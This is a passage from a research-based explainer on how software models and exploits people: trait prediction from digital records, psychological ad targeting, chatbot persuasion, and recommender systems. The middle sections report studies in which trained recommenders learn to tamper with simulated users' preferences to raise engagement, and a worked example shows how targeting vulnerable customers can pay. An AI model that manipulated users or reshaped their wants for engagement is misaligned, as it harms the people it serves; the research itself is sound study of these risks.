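Narrow systems such as the penny machines and the choice-steering networks have captured people's habits of choice in repeated tasks, including some of their biases. Narrow systems can also learn more complicated judgements. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) predicted whether each of 297 people would recognise particular emails as phishing scams, which imitate trustworthy senders. Its models used the person's earlier answers and beat a standard psychological model. One was a fairly simple network specific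 to the task, although it relied on a ready-made language encoder to turn emails into numbers. The most accurate was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained further on the same data.

ToMnet is still the best example of a narrow system modeling goals and false beliefs, which it did for simulated agents in a maze. The strong results on predicting what people in stories believe, and how people behave in unfamiliar experiments, come from general language models or systems built on them. There is less evidence about human motives. A system may forecast that someone will pay for reassurance, but none of these experiments located a representation of that wish and changed it to see whether the forecast changed.

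A system doesn't need to be general to model habits, biases and simple preferences, but it more plausibly does to have the open-ended understanding that lets a person anticipate a stranger's reaction to an unfamiliar situation. Even then, a general system needn't be highly capable, since models with 7 billion parameters are weak by 2026 standards and still track simple beliefs. A company could also build a general system into a narrow product, such as one that only sells loans, and the product's model of the customer would come from that system.

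## Can software find and use a particular person's vulnerabilities?

A company that sells loans through a chatbot could use software to estimate which customers are anxious, lonely or short of money, and adjust its offers to match. This takes two steps, inferring something about a person and then profiting from it. The evidence for the first step is much better than for the second.

### What a few likes give away

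Facebook users can "like" pages about bands, brands, television series and much else. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also taken a personality test. They made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, and entered 1 for a like and 0 otherwise. They then compressed the columns into 100 components, each a weighted mixture of likes that tend to occur together. To predict a trait, they fitted a weighted sum of the components, for example:

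age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's scores on the components, and the other numbers come from fitting the formula to people whose ages are known. For yes-or-no attributes, a similar sum gives a probability. In effect, each like adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, though the model doesn't show why. Likes also revealed things people hadn't announced. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on weaker clues from popular pages such as "Britney Spears".

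The model distinguished gay from straight men with 88% accuracy, meaning that if it scores one randomly chosen man from each group, it ranks them correctly 88% of the time. This is not the chance that it is right about a single man. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off wrongly flags 10% of straight men. The model would correctly flag about 65% of gay men, but because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, only about 23% of the men it flagged would be gay.

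For traits that come in degrees, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations, which run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that with a correlation of 0.40, likes and test scores share only 16% of their variation. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation implies how often the model would rank two random people correctly, so all the results can go on one scale, on which guessing would get 50%.

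| Attribute | Reported accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% | 95% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% | 88% |
| Age | 0.75 | 77% |
| Openness to experience | 0.43 | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 63% |
| Parents separated before user was 21 | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | 55% |

The model was therefore much better at demographic facts than at personality or happiness, which would be more useful to a manipulator.

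*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported that predictions from Facebook likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own test scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. On the same scale, that is 69% of pairs against 66%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse. But the researchers measured accuracy against people's answers to a questionnaire, and they had fitted the program to such answers. The friends had no such training, and they may know things that no personality test covers, such as who has just lost a job.

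Personality predictions have remained about this accurate. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and phone call records give similar results. Financial circumstances are about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43.

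Some researchers have predicted vulnerabilities directly. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* reports moderate success in identifying people with a tendency towards compulsive use of social networks. Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to predict which of them had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. When given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, their model ranked the two correctly about 69% of the time. Predictions from betting records seem to be more accurate. Murch and colleagues (2023) compared the records of about 9,000 customers of a Quebec gambling site with the customers' answers to a questionnaire on problem gambling, and the resulting model ranked about 84% of such pairs correctly.

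Language models have made it easier to infer personal details, because nobody has to collect training data for each kind of detail. Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and asked for details such as their age, income and home town. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. They counted only details that human readers had been able to work out from the comments, so the result mainly shows that software can do the work of a patient human reader much faster.

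### From a trait to a sale

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known test of the second step. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by personality, so Matz and colleagues chose ten likes typical of extraverts and ten typical of introverts. They then showed women in both groups advertisements for a British beauty retailer. *Study shows how easy and effective it is for Facebook ads* (Jarrett, 2017) quotes one ad for extraverts, "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are", and one for introverts, "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each group saw both kinds of ad, so only half of the campaign matched its audience.

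The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 390 purchases. Matching ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people and mismatched ads to 9.8, so people who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy. Matching gained one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 people who saw the ad. Almost nobody bought anything, but the retailer could still profit from the difference, because each purchase cost it about £8 in advertising with matching ads and £12.70 with mismatched ones.

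In a second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 1.31 times as likely to install it after a matching ad. Nearly all of this gain came from people who scored low on openness, meaning that they prefer the familiar. A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was more introverted than average. An ad about winding down after a hard day got 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual ad about "intense action".

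Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the researchers had not controlled who saw which ad. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's algorithm selected who within each audience saw each ad, and it is designed to favor people who are likely to respond. The introverts who saw the introverted ad may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the extraverted one. If the first group was already more inclined to buy, it would have bought more even if matching the ad to personality made no difference.

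In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that this was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The effects also remained when they accounted for age, although people could still have differed in ways nobody measured. In the beauty campaign, matching ads got no more clicks than mismatched ones, yet 4.6% of people who clicked on a matching ad bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. Perhaps the matching ads put people in a better mood to buy, or attracted a different set of people. To find out, researchers would have to assign individuals to ads at random before the algorithm chose who would see each ad.

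Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't exploitation as defined here, because introversion is not a weakness and buying a lipstick usually does no harm. Matz and colleagues warn that someone could aim casino ads at people with traits linked to compulsive gambling, but for ethical reasons they began with ordinary consumer products.

### What Cambridge Analytica could do

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica said it could do something similar with voters. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success in using people's psychological vulnerabilities to change their votes, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. The company closed in 2018. Investigators have established much more about how it got its data than about whether its methods worked.

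The US Federal Trade Commission (2019) alleged that Cambridge Analytica took its idea from the Cambridge research, after Nix and his colleagues learned of an algorithm that could predict personality from Facebook likes. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, then collected data through a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Cambridge Analytica did not contest the case, and the FTC's rules allow the agency to treat uncontested allegations as facts. But the case was about deceiving people over their data, and it did not examine whether the company had changed any votes.

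The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. It confirmed that the company had predicted personality traits and political leanings for about 30 million American voters, mostly with free, widely used software. The regulator thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and it found that some of the company's staff doubted them. It could not determine which of the data, if any, the company had used in any specific part of a campaign.

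The company appears not to have been involved in Vote Leave's campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* repeats the common claim that it was. The ICO found no involvement in the referendum beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party. It also said that Kogan's data could not have been used because he had supplied data about American voters.

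The company's targeting may have had an effect, but nobody measured one, and most of its reputation for controlling voters came from its own sales pitch.

### Messages written for one reader

Matz's early campaigns needed people to write each version of an ad, but language models can now write a different one for every reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models one-line instructions, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". In the first experiments, people compared ads written for opposite personalities. Extraverts tended to prefer the ads written for extraverts, and people high in openness also tended to prefer those written for them. Ads matched to agreeableness had no advantage.

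The effects on people's willingness to spend money were weaker. In one experiment, people who saw several ads said they would pay more for a phone if its ad suited their level of extraversion. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version. They still rated matching messages as more persuasive, but matching did not reliably increase how much they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician.

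Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) did not find that personalising messages made them more persuasive. Their website put visitors' demographic and political details into instructions for GPT-4, which wrote each visitor a message on a political issue. Across 8,587 people, personalised messages changed opinions by 4.8 percentage points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also reported that customised and generic messages both changed people's attitudes, but that customisation added little.

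By contrast, an experiment with live debates suggests that personal information can make software more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that targeting can work only if different people respond differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and sometimes gave the opponent facts such as the participant's age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Without them, its advantage was about a quarter of that size and could have been chance. The 81% figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%.

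These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Suppose that of 100 introverts, 10 respond to a generic ad, 11 to an ad for introverts and 7 to an ad for extraverts. The matching ad gets 57% more responses than the mismatched one, but only 10% more than the generic one. Matz's studies mostly compared matching ads with mismatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones, which is more relevant to a company deciding whether to personalise its ads.

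The experiments also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an ad was, and someone may admire an ad without changing their mind. A debate gives the program several chances to use what it knows and to respond to objections, which a single message does not. But conversation can't be the whole explanation. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalising conversations with chatbots added less than one percentage point on average. (The effect of a model's size is a separate matter.)

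Telling people that ads are targeted seems to offer little protection. In one experiment by Matz's team, people still preferred ads that matched their personality when they knew that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a similar result for warnings about political ads.

A program may be able to influence a user without knowing anything about them, if the user thinks it does. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, gave 441 people a fake personality test and then showed them all the same vague profile, which most rated as moderately to highly accurate. They then saw photographs of invented politicians, and in one group some photographs had a badge saying "+90% compatibility". That group was noticeably more willing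 to vote for the politicians with badges, although the program had assigned the badges without using their answers. In a second experiment, the program showed some faces repeatedly beforehand to influence people covertly, but this had no significant effect.

### Why a poor guess can still pay

Predictions that are often wrong about individuals can still be profitable. Suppose 1% of a million people are vulnerable to an offer that costs one cent per person to show. Each vulnerable person who sees it brings in 50 cents on average, and nobody else buys. Showing it to everyone would cost $10,000 and bring in $5,000. But if a model flags 20,000 people and 10% of them are vulnerable, ten times the rate expected by chance, showing the offer only to them would cost $200 and bring in $1,000, even though the model is wrong about 90% of the people it flags.

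| | Offer shown to everyone | Offer shown to those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Vulnerable people reached | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who are vulnerable | 1% | 10% |
| Cost per vulnerable person reached | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $200 |
| Revenue | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit or loss | –$5,000 | $800 |

The model is wrong about nine of every ten people it flags and misses four fifths of the vulnerable, but it turns a loss into a profit. In general, an offer is profitable if the share of vulnerable people among those who see it, multiplied by what each of them brings in, is more than the cost of showing it once. A mistake costs the seller one cent, while a doctor who was wrong this often would do serious harm, so a model too inaccurate for diagnosis may be good enough for a sales campaign.

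If scores follow bell curves, a model with these results would rank about 81% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than Murch and colleagues achieved with betting records but considerably better than anyone has done with personality and likes. With a weaker model, the seller would have to flag fewer people or earn more from each.

The calculation depends on vulnerable people bringing in more money than others. Customers did not have to be vulnerable in the beauty campaign, but in some businesses vulnerable customers do bring in the most money.

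### When the vulnerable are the best customers

Gambling companies depend heavily on a few people. In *Patterns of Play* (2022), a study of nearly 140,000 British online accounts, the 5% of betting accounts that lost the most provided more than four fifths of the revenue from betting. Some of those customers could presumably afford their losses, but others could not. A company that ranks customers by expected losses and gives the most attention to those at the top will reach many problem gamblers without trying to identify them.

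Whether companies do this deliberately is harder to prove, though exploitation doesn't require intent. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the British company Sky Bet had marked a recovering gambling addict as a customer to "win back", according to data he had obtained about himself. The campaign group Clean Up Gambling alleged that Sky Bet was misusing personal data to target vulnerable gamblers. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator reprimanded the company for unlawfully passing visitors' data to advertising firms before the visitors could refuse, but found no evidence of deliberate misuse to target vulnerable people.

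Betting companies can also use the same data to protect people. A prediction that someone is losing control could trigger a free bet or a call from a member of staff who offers to close the account. Which one it triggers depends on the objective the software is given, as with the two trustees that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on one small model.

The evidence about advertising to distressed teenagers is thinner. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook had prepared for an advertiser. The document described how the company could tell when young people felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook confirmed the analysis existed but said it used anonymous, combined data and that the company did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company had noticed when teenage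 girls deleted selfies and used this to help advertisers sell them beauty products. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her account. Neither the document nor the testimony includes data on whether such ads worked.

In 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that Epsilon, a large marketing company, would pay $150 million to settle a criminal case. Epsilon admitted that employees had sold lists of likely customers to people running postal frauds, including false prize notices and bogus psychic letters. Many of the victims were elderly. The lists covered more than 30 million people. Epsilon had made them by using records of past purchases to predict who would respond to each client's mailings, and people who had answered one fraudulent letter resembled those who would answer the next.

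Software can also write fraudulent messages. In 2025 the researcher Fred Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers in the United States, and about 11% clicked on a link. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the experiment shows that chatbot-written emails can work, but not that they work better than a human fraudster's.

An advertising system may find a fraudster's victims even if the fraudster doesn't try to target them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had estimated in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the documents, users who clicked on scam ads were also likely to see more of them, because the system chooses ads based on each person's apparent interests.

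## Do recommender systems exploit their users or serve them?

An advertising system that shows more scam ads to people who click on them works much like the software that arranges social media feeds. Both learn what each person responds to and show them more of it. This is often useful, because nobody can read everything other people post. But it can also keep people doing something they would rather stop.

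### How a feed ranker works

A feed ranker is a recommender system that orders the posts or videos in a user's feed. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then sorts the candidates by score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

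Suppose a ranker has to order two posts, a friend's holiday photo and an insulting post about the user's political party.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as ten likes | Score if a reply counts as one like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Insult | 2% | 4% | 0.42 | 0.06 |

A recommender system can rank an insulting post above a photo if the company values replies highly, and below it otherwise. Furious replies count as much as friendly ones, and the score doesn't include how the user feels afterwards. Companies also run experiments to see which version of a ranker keeps people coming back.

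### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Companies often treat engagement as a sign that users like what they see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to the mistake of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

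In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has two selves. The reflective self wants to watch a certain number of videos and then do something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, and if that video appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

The model has four quantities. While the user still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average, and W is the value of what she could otherwise do in that time. After each video, q is the chance that she still wants another. The chance that a video hooks her impulsive self is p, which they call "moreishness". On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos, and then watches another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want. This gives:

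videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants five videos on average, and each leaves her 0.6 better off than her next best activity, for a total of 3. Every further video is worth nothing to her, so watching it leaves her 1 worse off than her next best activity. The platform can choose between kinds of video that differ only in moreishness.

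| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises viewing time will choose a moreishness of 3/4, which leaves the user no better off than if she had never visited. If it chooses a higher value, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

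The platform in the model wants to make its users happy, but viewing time can mislead it. If it improved its videos so that the user wanted six instead of five, she would watch six, the same number as when moreishness is 1/2. Her welfare would be 3.6 instead of 2, but the platform couldn't tell the two cases apart from her viewing time.

The same feed can therefore both serve and exploit a user in one sitting. The first five videos give her something she wants. The rest raise the platform's score by exploiting one of her weaknesses, which leaves her worse off, although nobody intends this.

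In the model, the user can foresee how much she will gain or lose from a visit on average, so she never visits when she expects to lose. Real people may misjudge this, so the model probably understates the possible harm in this respect. On the other hand, the model doesn't show how much online content resembles potato chips. Some of it is more like salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and some videos may be both more moreish and more valuable.

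### Changing what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks learns to change people so that they become more predictable. He suggests that this could make their politics more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

Suppose a man opens a video app to learn to bake. The app serves his existing wants if it shows him bread recipes. It exploits a weakness if it shows him street fights because he finds it hard to look away. It alters his wants if it shows him videos that gradually make him angrier about politics, and then gets more clicks by showing him videos that appeal to that anger.

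A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each item and shows whichever scores highest. The same algorithm can serve users or exploit them, depending on whether they would want what it picks on reflection. For the system to learn to change what users want in order to get more clicks, its training has to count later clicks as well as the next one. Without that, a feed may still change users' tastes by accident, but its training doesn't specifically favour changes that lead to more clicks.

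A recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Training that rewards only the current prediction should hide the benefit of changing users. They tested this with a game in which a program could take half a point now or give it up to gain a full point in the next round. When they trained programs on the current round's score alone, ordinary training almost always produced programs that took the half point.

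The researchers then trained many programs side by side, and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this selection, the programs often learned to give up the half point, because a program that had done so in one round scored better in the next and was more likely to be copied. A different learning method sometimes produced the same behaviour without copying, so rewarding only immediate results isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

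Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With the copying step, it became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. Companies do something similar when they test several rankers and keep the one with the best long-run results, though Krueger and colleagues didn't test a real platform. The extra change in interests appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders may not learn to gain from changing users' interests.

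In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender with Q-learning, the method Dezfouli and colleagues used as a stand-in for people. The program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It recorded only how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked. One user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others.

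For left-wing users, the program typically spent the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan, so these users became more likely to click on left-wing articles, which the program showed them for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not polarise centrists, because the simulation included no way to do so.

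Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". A program tampers if its recommendations would have been different had they been unable to affect the user's preferences. But in this simulation, tampering earned few extra clicks. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many.

Tampering was more effective in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' final tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

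| What training rewarded | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement and the two other measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training a recommender for long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the results worthless before their tastes changed. The recommender trained only on users' next response also changed their tastes, though less. Adding the other two measures to the training objective prevented most of the damage but reduced engagement somewhat.

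These simulations show that a simple algorithm can learn to change people without any model of their minds, provided that some change increases its reward and the training can detect the increase. They don't show that real people can be changed in this way, because the researchers built the effects into their simulated users. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say its extent in practice "has yet to be measured". Kasirzadeh and Evans's assumption about polarisation is also uncertain, since field experiments that showed people more of the other side's content have had mixed results.

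Some real platforms meet at least one of the conditions. Facebook and YouTube have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which can reward long-run engagement. Even so, Russell's emphasis on predictability seems too strong. A user who always closes the app after one minute is predictable but earns the company little. A recommender trained to maximise engagement is rewarded for making people more predictable only when this also makes them more engaged.

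### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranker gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much answers typically vary). But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 SD. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24 SD), and people felt worse about that side after reading them.

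This is some of the best evidence that a deployed feed exploits weaknesses. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet the political tweets it showed them were ones they said they wanted less. The comparison also accounted for who people followed. However, it covered only the top ten tweets at one moment, and people may say they dislike angry politics because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy it.

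Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues picked each user's ten favourites from the collected tweets, the feed was less angry and partisan. But this was mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Experiments on real feeds

The largest experiments on feed ranking found almost no effect on people's politics. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The researchers reported in 2023 that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared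 posts or showed people fewer like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

Experiments with YouTube's recommendations have had similar results. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. Nearly 9,000 people used the site, some with balanced recommendations and others with recommendations slanted towards one side. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy, though they used the site only briefly.

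By contrast, changing the amount of hostile content did affect people's feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the opposing political party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups saw their usual feeds.

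People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the recent rise in American polarisation. Both figures are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while using the feed, and those who saw more reported more anger, but their emotions over the whole week didn't differ significantly.

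Neither change significantly affected time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts in general got more than other posts. X could perhaps have shown fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. If so, part of the harm may come from carelessness rather than exploitation, since a company that gains nothing from hurting its users isn't exploiting them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and likewise reports that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement.

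*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the latest large experiment on X, helps to explain why results differ. It randomly assigned 4,965 users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

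Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. People who later turned it off still followed these accounts and saw their posts. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the one on Facebook and Instagram did, can therefore miss an effect the algorithm had years earlier.

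This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't confirm Russell's claim. The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because conservative users are more profitable or predictable. The change in opinions may have been a side effect of promoting popular posts, or may have reflected the preferences of the platform's owner. Neither switch affected polarisation or well-being. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also older and more educated on average than the other group. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

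The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that recommender systems exploit people's existing weaknesses than that they profitably change what people want. The results are also consistent with feeds serving people much of the time, since users in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

### Slow effects and misleading correlations

Short experiments can miss effects that build up slowly. The estimate of 0.12 SD in the X experiment has a margin of error of about 0.09. If a feed changed opinions by 0.01 SD a week, the change after seven weeks would be 0.07 SD, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. After two years at that rate, the change would be about 1 SD, though most such effects probably level off or fade. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects they found were small by the usual standards, but pointed out that people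 have been using algorithmic feeds for years.

Experiments on individuals also leave out changes to the whole platform. If angry posts get more attention, writers learn to produce angrier posts, and these appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two kinds of feed would then understate what the algorithm has done. (Harm to society as a whole is a separate question.)

Correlations can also make recommender systems look more harmful than they are. A lonely teenager may spend more time on social media because she is lonely, so a link between heavy use and unhappiness doesn't show that the feed caused either. Studies of extremist videos on YouTube found that viewers often arrived through links on other sites or through channels they had already subscribed to, although researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people to the videos step by step.

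Paying people to stop using a platform avoids this problem. In experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people who gave up social media were no less happy on average, and some were happier. In another experiment, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But someone who leaves Facebook also gives up advertisements, arguments and messages from friends, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect was due to ranking.

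### Addictive design in court

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to both as a child because of their attention-grabbing design. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), the jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million owed by Meta and $1.8 million by Google. Snap and TikTok, also defendants, settled.

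Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified, according to the law firm Clyde & Co in *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation*. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

The verdict is weaker evidence about feed ranking than the experiments are. It concerns one person and the design of whole products, including features such as notifications and autoplay. A civil jury also only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not. The size of the award doesn't measure the harm either, since one juror said the jury wanted the companies to "feel it", as Michigan Public reported in *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

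A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was about failing to protect young users from sexual predators. More than 2,200 plaintiffs are making claims like K.G.M.'s in a combined federal case.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to grant Meta and Google a new trial. She rejected their argument that they were protected by Section 230, a US law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). According to K.G.M.'s lawyers, the court also found the evidence sufficient (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

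Meta and YouTube appealed the verdict in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta had already told The American Bazaar (2026) that it expected to win because it considers the case an attempt to get around Section 230 and constitutional free speech protections. If a higher court agrees, it could overturn the verdict without deciding whether Instagram or YouTube is addictive.

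## Do weak language models manipulate people as well as strong ones?

A feed ranker can only choose among what people have already posted, whereas a chatbot writes its own messages and can answer objections. Stronger language models write better, but they seem only slightly better than weak ones at influencing people through short messages, flattery and companionship. The gap is probably wider when a system has to plan ahead or persuade someone who resists.

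### One message at a time

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. The smallest model had about 70 million parameters. The largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the best available and probably had more than 300 billion. Most of the 25,982 participants read one message and then rated their agreement with a policy, while a control group read nothing.

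A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. The effect of size followed this formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

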